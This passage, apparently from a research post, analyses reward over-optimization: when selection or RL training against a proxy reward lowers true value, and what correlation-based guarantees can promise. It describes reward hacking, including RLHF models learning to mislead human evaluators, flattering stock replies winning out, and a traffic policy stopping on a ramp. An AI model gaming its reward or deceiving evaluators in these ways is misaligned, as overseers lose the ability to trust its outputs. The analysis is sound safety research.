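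For example, suppose half of all answers are correct. Scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25 for wrong ones. If we set V to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the error averages zero in both groups. The chance that an answer is correct, m(u), peaks at 75% at a score of 2.8, then falls to 32% at 6 and 2% at 8. Best-of-N is most accurate with a few dozen draws, and its accuracy drops below the base model's 50% only after roughly 50,000. Fewer than one answer in a million scores above 6, so a developer would be unlikely to observe the decline in m directly. Yano and colleagues' method for deciding when to stop sampling fits two normal curves to the scores, so it relies on the tails being normal.

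### Two dependent cases

In the first of the two cases that Majka and El-Mhamdi study, V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. Then m is a straight line:

m(u) = u · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

At high thresholds, average true value is about this slope times the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which ensures a positive slope, but the slope is positive whenever a + c is positive. The condition on second derivatives above reduces to almost the same requirement, a + c ≥ 0. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and average true value falls without limit as the threshold rises. An ordinary sample would make this easy to foresee, because V and U already have a correlation of −0.35 in the base distribution. Joint normality is unusual in that m follows the same line at extreme scores as at ordinary ones.

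They conclude that a negative covariance raises average true value at a given threshold. High-value outputs then tend to have negative errors, so they need more true value to reach the threshold. But changing the covariance also changes the share of outputs that pass. The table shows the results for a = 4 and b = 1 when that share is held fixed instead.

| Covariance c | Average V per point of score | Average V among the top 1% |
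|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 4.62 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.77 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 5.04 |

For the same amount of selection, a positive covariance is better here. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, designers who can't count on light-tailed errors need some other reassurance, such as "a story for why non-independence works in your favor". A positive covariance between normal variables would be one such story, although the benefit in this example is small.

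In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, V is exponential with mean 1, and outputs with low true value tend to have large errors. For an output of true value v, the chance that the error exceeds x is

exp(−v((x/η)^κ − 1))

for x above a minimum error η. Averaged over all outputs, the error is Pareto with index κ. (Their shape parameter b is κ + 1.) Among outputs with an error above a high threshold t, true value is exponential with mean (η/t)^κ, and these outputs make up nearly all of those that pass. Average true value therefore falls to zero, its minimum. With η = 1 and t = 100, it is about 0.01 for κ = 1 and about 0.000001 for κ = 3, so it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

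This result reverses the usual lesson about heavy tails, but mainly because of how optimization is measured. Average true value and the share of outputs that pass the threshold are both about (η/t)^κ, so if the optimizer keeps one output in a million, average true value is about one millionth whatever κ is. Changing κ stretches or compresses the errors without changing their order, so at very high scores the same outputs rank highest.

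For κ = 3 and η = 1, the collapse comes late and suddenly.

| Threshold | Share of outputs kept | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 1 |
| 6 | 1.2% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.001 |

Under the base distribution, V and U have a correlation of 0.65. A developer who graded a few hundred outputs would find that the highest-scoring 1% were on average more than three times as good as the rest. The developer would have no reason to suspect that the highest-scoring of 100,000 outputs would usually be almost worthless.

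## When training changes more than the distribution of scores

Thresholds, best-of-N and the exact KL-penalized optimum all change the probabilities of equally scored outputs by the same factor. Gradient training need not, because it adjusts network weights that each affect many outputs. It may make a flattering answer ten times as likely while barely changing the probability of a careful answer with the same score. The average true value at that score would then fall, and the m(u) measured on base outputs would no longer apply. This is the most serious reason to doubt that independence under the base distribution is enough to predict what happens to a trained model.

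### Splitting the KL divergence

The chain rule for KL divergence separates the two kinds of change. Let π_U be the distribution of scores under the trained policy, and π(· | u) the distribution of its outputs among those with score u. With π₀ marking the same things for the base model,

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π_U‖π₀_U) + E_π[ KL( π(· | U) ‖ π₀(· | U) ) ].

The first term measures how much training has changed the frequency of each score. The second, the within-score divergence, measures how much training has changed the relative frequencies of outputs with the same score. It is zero exactly when the policy is score-only, as it is under the method Kwa and colleagues use to prove Theorem 3.

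Average true value splits in a similar way. If m_π(u) is the average true value of the trained policy's outputs at score u, then

E_π[V] = E_π[m(U)] + E_π[m_π(U) − m(U)].

Graded base outputs can give an estimate of m, and hence of the first term. The second term is zero under score-only optimization but can be positive or negative under other kinds of training.

The within-score divergence can be large even when the second term is small. Suppose training makes a model open every answer with "Certainly", which affects neither the score nor the true value. This raises the divergence but leaves m unchanged.

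The three policies below show what can go wrong in the standard normal example. Each shifts the averages of V and X without changing their variances, and each reaches an average score of 3.77.

| What training raises | Average V | Average X | Divergence in scores (nats) | Within-score divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V and X equally (exponential tilting) | 1.88 | 1.88 | 3.55 | 0 |
| Only V | 3.77 | 0 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
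| Only X | 0 | 3.77 | 3.55 | 3.55 |

V and X are independent under all three policies, so checking for induced dependence wouldn't distinguish them. Total divergence doesn't distinguish the best policy from the worst either, since it is 7.1 nats for both. When V and X are independent at the base, any of these outcomes is possible unless something also limits the within-score divergence.

Limiting the within-score divergence does help. A proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the fact that moving K nats from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ can change its average by at most σ√(2K). In this example, the true value V has a standard deviation of 1/√2 among base outputs with the same score, so a within-score divergence of δ can change average true value by at most √δ. Cancelling the whole gain of 1.88 takes at least 3.55 nats, but 0.1 nats could reduce the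 gain by 0.32.

### How much divergence reinforcement learning uses

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements on this point in 2022, using GPT-3 models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as a measure of true value.

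With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the method and the reward model. (This β is a fitted constant, not the KL penalty.) Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats.

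OpenAI found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize, so the same divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. Best-of-N's divergence grows like log N. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step modifies the policy left by the previous one.

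Some of the extra divergence may be harmless. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. The extra divergence may also come from changes in the distribution of scores. In the normal example, a policy that reduces the variance of its scores to 1% of the base variance adds 1.8 nats of divergence, even if it treats equally scored outputs alike. Gao and colleagues didn't measure how much each kind of change contributed, so their result doesn't show how far m had moved.

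Gao and colleagues' experiments with a KL penalty are harder to reconcile with exponential tilting. At a given divergence, the penalty gave the policy a higher proxy score but not a measurably higher gold score. Its effect on the gold score resembled stopping training early. If V and X were independent and normal, and the penalty only moved the policy closer to an exact tilt, both scores should have improved. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

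More recent research suggests that the extra divergence comes from the training method, because sampling can optimize a score with very little unnecessary divergence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a variant of best-of-N that draws a Poisson-distributed number of outputs. When scores are uniformly distributed under the base policy, the variant's divergence exceeds that of the optimal tilt by at most 0.007 nats. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports earlier findings that, for a given divergence, judges often prefer best-of-N's answers at a higher rate than those from KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

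### Outputs the base model almost never produces

Kosoy objected to independence mainly because a proxy can behave differently in a new domain. For example, smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but in a world where lifelike dolls far outnumber people, counting smiles would be almost useless for estimating happiness. Likewise, an expert can usually judge how good a proposal for making AI safe is by reading it, but that judgement could fail completely if the proposal contained manipulation more skilful than any human could manage.

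Suppose manipulative proposals make up one in 10¹⁵ of the base model's outputs. They have a negligible effect on any ordinary correlation between V and X, so a researcher could sample billions of outputs and find no sign of dependence. A sample alone is therefore not enough to justify assuming independence for these proposals.

Selection can also make rare outputs more common, but how much depends on the method. Best-of-N never multiplies an output's probability by more than N, so with N = 60,000, manipulative proposals would make up at most 6 in 100 billion selected outputs. A different policy with the same KL divergence of 10 nats could produce them about 31% of the time. This is possible because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the increase in probability. For an output this rare, the divergence is only about 35 nats even if the policy produces nothing else.

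In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) class this kind of failure among those that selection alone can cause, since selecting high scores is enough if the old relation between proxy and goal breaks down there. Gradient training can cause it in another way, because a network that learns from ordinary outputs to add a little flattery may become more likely to produce extreme flattery, even if it has never produced any before.

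For instance, suppose each flattering phrase adds the same amount θ to the log-probability of an answer, relative to an answer with none. If training on answers with one or two such phrases raises θ by 1, the relative probability of an answer with one phrase grows by a factor of 2.7. For an answer with 20 phrases, it grows by a factor of almost 500 million, even though training never scored an answer with that many.

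*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial reply for policy gradients, the usual family of reinforcement-learning methods for language models, which adjust a model's weights in the direction that raises average reward fastest. It proves that if the proxy and true rewards differ only on outputs that are sufficiently improbable at the start of training, training on either reward gives almost the same policy. This holds even if the algorithm computes the exact gradient, which takes every possible output into account.

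But the meaning of "sufficiently improbable" depends heavily on how long training lasts. For the two policies to stay within ε of each other up to time T, the theorem requires the initial probability of the misjudged outputs to be at most

2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error and B limits the size of the features that describe each output. With B = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about one in a million at T = 1 and two in 10¹⁵ at T = 3. The theorem therefore gives some protection against rare errors early in training, and very little later unless those outputs are extraordinarily rare.

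### Favouring one way to earn a score

Training can also change true value at scores the base model reaches easily. In an example from the forum discussion, people judge alignment research partly by its source. An AI system can't change the source of its papers, so if reviewers distrust that source, the papers must make up for it in some other way. Its highly rated papers may then be quite unlike the highly rated papers that reviewers have seen before.

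Suppose that V and X are independent standard normal variables for papers from every source, and reviewers subtract 2 points from the system's papers. Human papers rated 3 have an average true value of 1.5. The system's papers need V + X = 5 for the same rating. If they reach it through selection from the system's base distribution, their true value averages 2.5, so the penalty makes them better on average than human papers with the same rating. If training instead adds 5 points of persuasiveness and nothing else, the true value of the system's papers rated 3 averages 0.

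Gradient training increases true value or error faster depending on which is easier to change. Suppose one parameter controls the average true value, V, and another controls the average error, X, and a unit increase in the second parameter raises average X three times as much as a unit increase in the first raises average V. Gradient ascent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the score, so the parameter for X moves three times as fast. Each unit it moves also has three times the effect, so error grows nine times as fast as true value.

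In the standard normal example without a KL penalty, an average score of 3.77 would then consist of 0.38 points of true value and 3.39 of error. The total divergence would be 5.8 nats, of which 2.3 are within-score, and true value at every score would be 1.5 lower than under the base policy. If V were easier to change than X, true value at every score would be 1.5 higher instead. V and X would be independent in either case.

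With a KL penalty, this policy eventually reaches the exact tilt, where V and X have risen equally, but getting there may take a long time. At β = 0.53, when the average of X has completed 90% of its eventual rise, the average of V has completed only 23%. A proof about the optimum doesn't apply to the policy if training stops at that point.

Some evidence suggests that language models rely on easy features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences were used as a stand-in for true value. Smaller models, and models with tighter KL budgets, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Keeping a model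 close to its base therefore doesn't ensure that the small change made by training is the right one. Correcting for length in training didn't remove over-optimization and may have made it worse.

### How policy gradients treat equal scores

The analysis by Shang and colleagues also explains why even a very simple policy gradient isn't score-only. A language model turns a number for each output, its logit, into a probability. If every output has its own independent logit, and r(y) is the reward of output y, the logit changes at the rate

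π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

Without the factor π(y), each logit would grow in proportion to its reward, apart from a term common to all outputs. After time t, training would produce exponential tilting with β = 1/t. The factor makes training favour outputs that are already likely, so two outputs with the same reward but different base probabilities get different weights.

This can undo the guarantee that independence gives under score-only optimization. Suppose V and X are independent, and each is 1 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise. Every wrong but flattering answer is the same stock reply. Every other kind of answer comes in so many wordings that no single wording has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The table shows the equation's results when the stock reply makes up 90% of outputs.

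| Answer | V | X | Score | Base probability | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4% | 0.5% |
| Correct and plain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16% | 1.9% |
| Wrong and flattering (stock reply) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16% | 90% |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64% | 7.6% |

The average score rises from 0.40 to 0.93, but average true value falls from 0.20 to 0.02. Because V and X are independent at the start, a method that uses only the score and favours higher scores could not have caused this fall. Exponential tilting to the same average score, for example, would have raised average true value to 0.46. Both cases start from the same joint distribution of V and X. The results differ because of how the probability of each kind of answer is divided among wordings, which doesn't affect a score-only method.

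This example exaggerates the problem for real networks, where similar wordings share features, so raising the probability of one correct answer also raises the others. If all the wordings of the correct, plain answer had identical features, they would together gain probability as fast as a single answer with a probability of 16%. The result therefore depends on how well a network generalizes across good answers compared with bad ones, as well as on the reward.

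Given enough time, the policy in the example would converge on the correct and flattering answers, because they score highest. Shang and colleagues prove that this can take arbitrarily long, using a case with a best output, a mediocre output and a set of bad ones. If the best output starts with a low enough probability, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre output and then barely changes, because the gradient nearly vanishes when one output has almost all the probability.

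As a result, some reward errors help. In one of their simulations, the best output has a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. Training on these true rewards stalls at the mediocre output. When the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, training goes straight to the best one. The error helps only because gradient training takes a less direct path. No such error could help at the exact optimum for a fixed divergence, because tilting by true value already gives the highest average true value that the divergence allows.

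Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on this path:

| Reward error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may end at the bad output |
| A likely bad output gets a mediocre score | Harmful, because training may stall there |
| An output scores too low or too high, but still below the initial average | Harmless, unless it is one of the best outputs |
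| A very unlikely output gets the wrong score | Harmless |
| A likely, mediocre output gets a low score | Helpful, because training avoids stalling there |

The theory assumes a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single prompt, so the researchers also tested its implications on language models. They trained four small models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model to represent true value. Reward models are usually evaluated by how often they rank a better answer above a worse one. The researchers changed this measure to ignore ranking mistakes in which every worse answer scored below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The categories seem useful, but they explain only part of what happens in training.

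In another test, Shang and colleagues gave a model instructions with two constraints, such as a requirement to begin the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for meeting either could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only fully correct answers could then teach it both. In some other cases, half credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

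### Changing the evaluator or the environment

So far, each output has had a fixed true value and a fixed score. Both can change when a policy affects the people who judge it or the world it acts in. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, which then slow the wind. They distinguish such causal effects, and the effects of other agents who pursue their own goals, from effects that come from selection alone.

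El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system that changes its users' tastes. Each item of content is a number, and the user starts with a preference for 0.2. The user's current preference is a weighted average of this starting point and everything the system has recommended. After each recommendation, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the system adjusts by a step whose size depends on a parameter ω. The user is most satisfied when an item matches their current preference.

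The proxy in this simulation gives the original preference ten times its true weight, so it underestimates how far recommendations change the user. Across random values of ω, proxy and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 draws, the highest true satisfaction was 56,539. The ω with the highest proxy satisfaction scored 61,099 on the proxy but had a true satisfaction of 986.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this suggestive rather than compelling, and the details support their caution. Satisfaction in a single round can reach 100,000 if the item matches the preference exactly, so one near-perfect match can account for an entire score. The simulation also uses best-of-100,000 selection, choosing among complete algorithms by their proxy score. If we treat each algorithm as an output, its true value already includes the effect on the user, and the selection is score-only. The failure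 then comes from the relationship between V and U under the base distribution of algorithms.

The choice of unit therefore matters. The true value of a single recommendation depends on what the user has already seen, which depends on the policy. A researcher who grades recommendations to users of the old system would measure the wrong values for the new one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the same point about testing, where the proxy is average performance on a fixed test set but the true goal is average performance on the data that appear after deployment. Penalizing changes in individual actions may not be enough here. Kwa and colleagues note that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed instead penalizing changes in the situations a policy reaches.

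Human evaluators are part of the environment too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Evaluation errors before | Evaluation errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

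RLHF increased human approval but not necessarily correctness. On question answering, evaluators also became more likely to approve wrong answers with complete confidence. Models optimized for the correct reward misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than optimization in general, caused the misleading behavior.

These results don't require the evaluators to have changed. Any given answer may fool people exactly as often as before, with training merely making deceptive answers more common. For score-only selection for approval to produce the same rise, approval would have to have been a very poor proxy from the start. Suppose evaluators either approve or reject each answer, and training only makes approved answers more frequent. The error rate among approved answers then stays the same, and the overall error rate moves towards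 it. The overall rate could reach 58.5% only if at least 58.5% of approved answers were wrong before training. If fewer were wrong, training must have changed which approved answers the model gave. This check is rough because the actual rewards weren't simple approvals and the tests pooled many questions.

A change of evaluator can also help. Developers can collect fresh human judgements during training and use them to replace the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k reward models each guide an equal share of the distance d, the gain in gold score becomes

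d(α − β log d + β log k).

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances are additive. Under these assumptions, replacing the reward model delays over-optimization but doesn't change α, so the part of the shortfall due to ordinary noise stays the same.

### Over-optimization with light-tailed scores

Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between true value V and error X explains why Gao and colleagues saw V fall, even though open reward models appear light-tailed. They conjecture that policies with large errors activate features of the reward model that people dislike. For instance, a reward model might overrate very long answers, and extreme length might also make an answer worse. They suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that optimizing for those errors would waste effort without lowering V.

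Their alternative explanation is heavy-tailed errors, either undetected in the open models or present only in OpenAI's. They looked for heavy tails by searching for token sequences with extreme rewards. The highest reward they found was about 2.2, on a sequence so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This looks nothing like catastrophic Goodhart, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

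A change in m during training could explain a decline under reinforcement learning, but not under best-of-N, which can't change m. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores rise and then fall under both methods. If errors had been independent of true value and log-concave for every prompt, best-of-N could never have lowered average true value as N grew. The decline under best-of-N therefore suggests that, for at least some prompts, errors under the base distribution depended on true value or weren't log-concave. It isn't evidence against using the base distribution to predict the outcome.

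Gao and colleagues favoured a similar explanation. They showed that gold score should always rise with proxy score if the errors are independent and normal, and they attributed the fall in gold score mainly to reward models failing outside their training data. They also found that larger reward models had a smaller β, which they interpreted as greater robustness.

### Selection as a null model

One of the forum post's authors replied to the objection that training isn't selection by arguing that selection should be the default assumption. A training algorithm has many biases of its own, but there is no reason to expect them to favour true value over error when the reward contains only the sum of the two. Anyone who expects training to do better or worse than selection should therefore explain why.

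The best evidence for this view is a finding by Gao and colleagues, cited by Buck, that proxy and gold scores were similarly related under reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Reinforcement learning gained less gold score at first for the same proxy score, but later reached a higher peak gold score. Any changes it made among outputs with the same proxy score therefore didn't leave true value consistently lower than best-of-N did. The similarity doesn't show that m stayed the same, because changes can cancel out in an average and two policies with the same average score can have different distributions of scores.

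*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds more recent support. It models optimization as choosing among independent normal rewards using noisy comparisons, and predicts how the best achievable gain grows with the number of comparisons. With proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the prediction accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, under both best-of-N and exponential tilting. But both methods reweight sampled answers by their scores, so they couldn't have revealed a change among answers with the same score. The paper leaves tests on trained policies to future work.

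Selection is a reasonable starting point for predicting the average result of ordinary reward training, but the evidence from trained policies comes mostly from small, older models. The gold standard in those experiments was a reward model, which may share some of the proxies' errors. Gao and colleagues assumed that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might fail for models that were.

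## Carrying evidence between the base distribution and the optimized policy

Before training, a developer can grade a sample of the base model's outputs and try to predict what optimization will do. Independence between V and X would help, but no ordinary sample can confirm it at the extreme scores that matter most. Correlation is much easier to measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that proxy and true reward are correlated under a base policy, and proves a lower bound on true reward after optimization. The bound applies to any kind of training, including training that changes the mix of outputs at a given score.

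### Reward hacking as a fall below the base

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with true reward under the base policy is r, where r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with lower average true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes proxies that nobody would choose, such as the negative of the true reward. Bad results from training on that proxy would hardly count as hacking.

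Independence is a stronger assumption. If V and X are independent with finite variances, U always has a positive correlation with V, which is 0.71 in the standard normal example. Independence also prevents optimization that uses only the score, and favours higher scores, from pushing average true value below its base level. In Catastrophic Goodhart, true value only returns to its base level, so this is not reward hacking in this sense. Majka and El-Mhamdi's exponential example is reward hacking, since V and U are positively correlated at the base but strict selection drives true value to its minimum.

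Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In four of them the agent acts repeatedly, so its policy affects which situations it meets. They therefore measured the correlation over situation-action pairs, weighted by how often the policy reaches them. This distribution is called the occupancy measure. For a chatbot, each pair is a prompt and an answer. The last three columns give the median true reward over five training runs.

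| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy optimized without a penalty | Best chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
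| Chatbot | Uses a reward model with 70 million parameters in place of one with 8 billion | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Rewards standing where all the tomatoes look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In every environment, the proxy was correlated with true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without a penalty brought true reward well below its level under that policy. In the traffic simulation, a car controlled by the trained policy stopped on the on-ramp. This raised the average speed because highway traffic flowed freely, but the cars behind the stopped one waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop like this, so the correlation under the base policy contained little information about this behavior.

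The results in the last column are somewhat better than a developer should expect, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at true reward, which a developer usually can't do. The exact strength mattered less with the chi-squared penalty, though. For the chatbot, it beat the base policy at five strengths spanning a factor of 100, while a KL penalty did so at only two neighbouring strengths. At the best strength of each, the five chatbots trained with chi-squared won 52% to 54% of comparisons with the base model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. With KL, the range was 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

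### From a correlation to a guarantee

Let G be the rise in the average proxy score, measured in standard deviations of the base scores. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of the optimized policy from the base. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues gives

(rise in average V) / σ_V ≥ (1/r) · ( G − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ),

where σ_V is the standard deviation of true value under the base policy.

The proof is short. Rescale V and U so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy, and call the results Ṽ and Ũ. Then write

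Ũ = rṼ + e.

The remainder e is the part of the score that a straight-line relationship with true value doesn't explain. It averages zero at the base and has variance 1 − r². Suppose training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor w, which may depend on anything about the output. The average of e then changes by E₀[(w − 1)e]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√( E₀[(w − 1)²] · E₀[e²] ) = √( χ² · (1 − r²) ).

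Any further rise in the score must come from rṼ. Subtracting and dividing by r gives the theorem.

The proof needs only the variance of e, because chi-squared divergence limits the variance of w, while KL divergence doesn't. In the earlier example, where the Pareto score has finite variance, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

The theorem also requires that the optimized policy produce only outputs that the base policy can produce. If the base never produces an output, a correlation measured at the base doesn't limit how bad that output can be. A language model gives nearly every string some probability, so the requirement usually holds technically, but making rare outputs much more likely can greatly increase the chi-squared divergence. Raising the share of manipulative proposals in the earlier example from one in 10¹⁵ to 1% adds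 only about 0.3 nats of KL divergence, but the chi-squared divergence is at least 100 billion.

When an agent acts repeatedly, the penalty must apply to the occupancy measure, not just to its choice of action in each situation. An insulin controller that gives slightly too little insulin each time barely changes its distribution of actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that essentially no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

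### How much the guarantee is worth

The standard normal example shows how conservative the theorem is. Keeping the top fraction p of outputs gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1.

| Share of outputs kept | Rise in score, G | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed rise in true value | Actual rise in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 4 | −0.02 | 0.99 |
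| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | −0.52 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −6.2 | 1.88 |

The guarantee disappears at about the top 21%. As p shrinks further, the divergence grows in proportion to 1/p, while the average score grows only like the square root of log(1/p).

Other methods don't help at high scores. Exponential tilting to the same average score as the top 1% has the same actual gain and a lower KL divergence, but its guarantee is −31. Even the policy with the smallest chi-squared divergence at that score has a guarantee of −4.9. The policy that maximizes the guarantee has a guaranteed gain of 0.34 and an actual gain of 0.74.

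The theorem gives no useful guarantee for policies that have moved as far from the base as those in typical reinforcement-learning experiments. Since chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1, a policy 10 nats from the base has a chi-squared divergence above 22,000. Its score would have to rise by more than 105 standard deviations with r = 0.71, or by 21 with r = 0.99, before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

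The guarantee can also fail to become positive for a proxy that looks good. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the guarantee never exceeds zero, and another in which maximizing the guarantee finds the best policy.

When prompts are pooled, a high correlation between V and U can mislead a developer who sees only that number. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and V and U both average 4 points higher on the second. Within each prompt, V and U have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5. The pooled correlation is 0.70, but it comes entirely from the difference between prompts, which training can't change. Choosing higher-scoring answers lowers true value on both prompts. The theorem still holds because its guarantee is never positive here.

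The experiments support the chi-squared penalty more than they support the guarantee. In all four environments with repeated actions, the best penalty strength was a fifth of the standard deviation of the proxy reward. The penalty recommended by the theorem is that weak only when r is about 0.98.

### The worst true value that fits the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improved the bound by solving for the worst case exactly. For any policy, they consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy, and find the one on which the policy does worst. The result is

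(rise in average V) / σ_V ≥ r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

They then train the policy to maximize the right-hand side.

The new bound is sharper, but it is positive for the same policies as the old one because both cross zero when G² = (1 − r²)χ². In the standard normal example, the guarantee improves from 0.13 to 0.14 for the top half and from −6.2 to −4.9 for the top 1%. Maximizing the new bound instead of the old one increases the guaranteed rise from 0.34 to 0.43, but reduces the actual rise from about 0.74 to about 0.65 because the policy stays closer to the base.

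Since the new bound is exact, some true value must have a correlation of 0.71 with the score and fall by 4.9 standard deviations on average when we keep the top 1% of outputs. This true value rises steadily with the score among the lower 99% of outputs, then drops by about 7.4 standard deviations at the cutoff. The correlation remains high despite this drop because only 1% of outputs lie above the cutoff.

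If V and X are independent, selecting for high scores can't lower average true value, so the worst possible outcome is no gain, instead of a loss of 4.9 standard deviations. If V and X are also normal, the exact gain is 1.88. A correlation alone describes the average trend over all base outputs and barely constrains the outputs with the highest scores.

The correlation is enough when the weight is a straight-line function of the score, as it is under a mild chi-squared penalty. The rise in average true value then depends only on the covariance between true value and score. In that case χ² equals G², the last term of the new bound vanishes, and the bound gives the actual gain. For the two dice with β = 2.5, that gain is exactly 7/12, whereas Theorem 5.1 guarantees only 0.34.

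### Robust training in practice

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one in the same five environments. The worst-case columns are in base standard deviations and assume the value of r used to train the robust policy.

| Environment | True reward, base | True reward, earlier method | True reward, robust method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
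| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The robust method had a better worst case in every environment, although the difference was small in the tomato environment. It also achieved a higher true reward than the base policy in every environment, whereas the earlier method did worse than the base policy in the pandemic environment. But the earlier method achieved a higher true reward than the robust method in three environments.

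But every worst case in the table is negative. The base policy scores 0 on this scale, so it has a better worst case than either method. Training could have kept the base policy, so the negative values also mean that it didn't find the best policy for its own objective. True reward did improve, but the bound doesn't guarantee that improvement.

Part of the difficulty is estimating how much more likely optimization has made each situation. Both methods train a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and use its output as the estimate. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, so the policy still visited some situations that the base policy never reached. Training it longer roughly halved these visits in the traffic simulation, and the robust method eliminated them.

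A version of the robust method assumes that true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. Liu and colleagues tried it in two environments, and its worst case was positive in both, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. These figures assume that the true reward uses the same features as the proxy. When they used the features of the actual true reward instead, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Like independence, this stronger assumption gives a useful guarantee only if it is correct.

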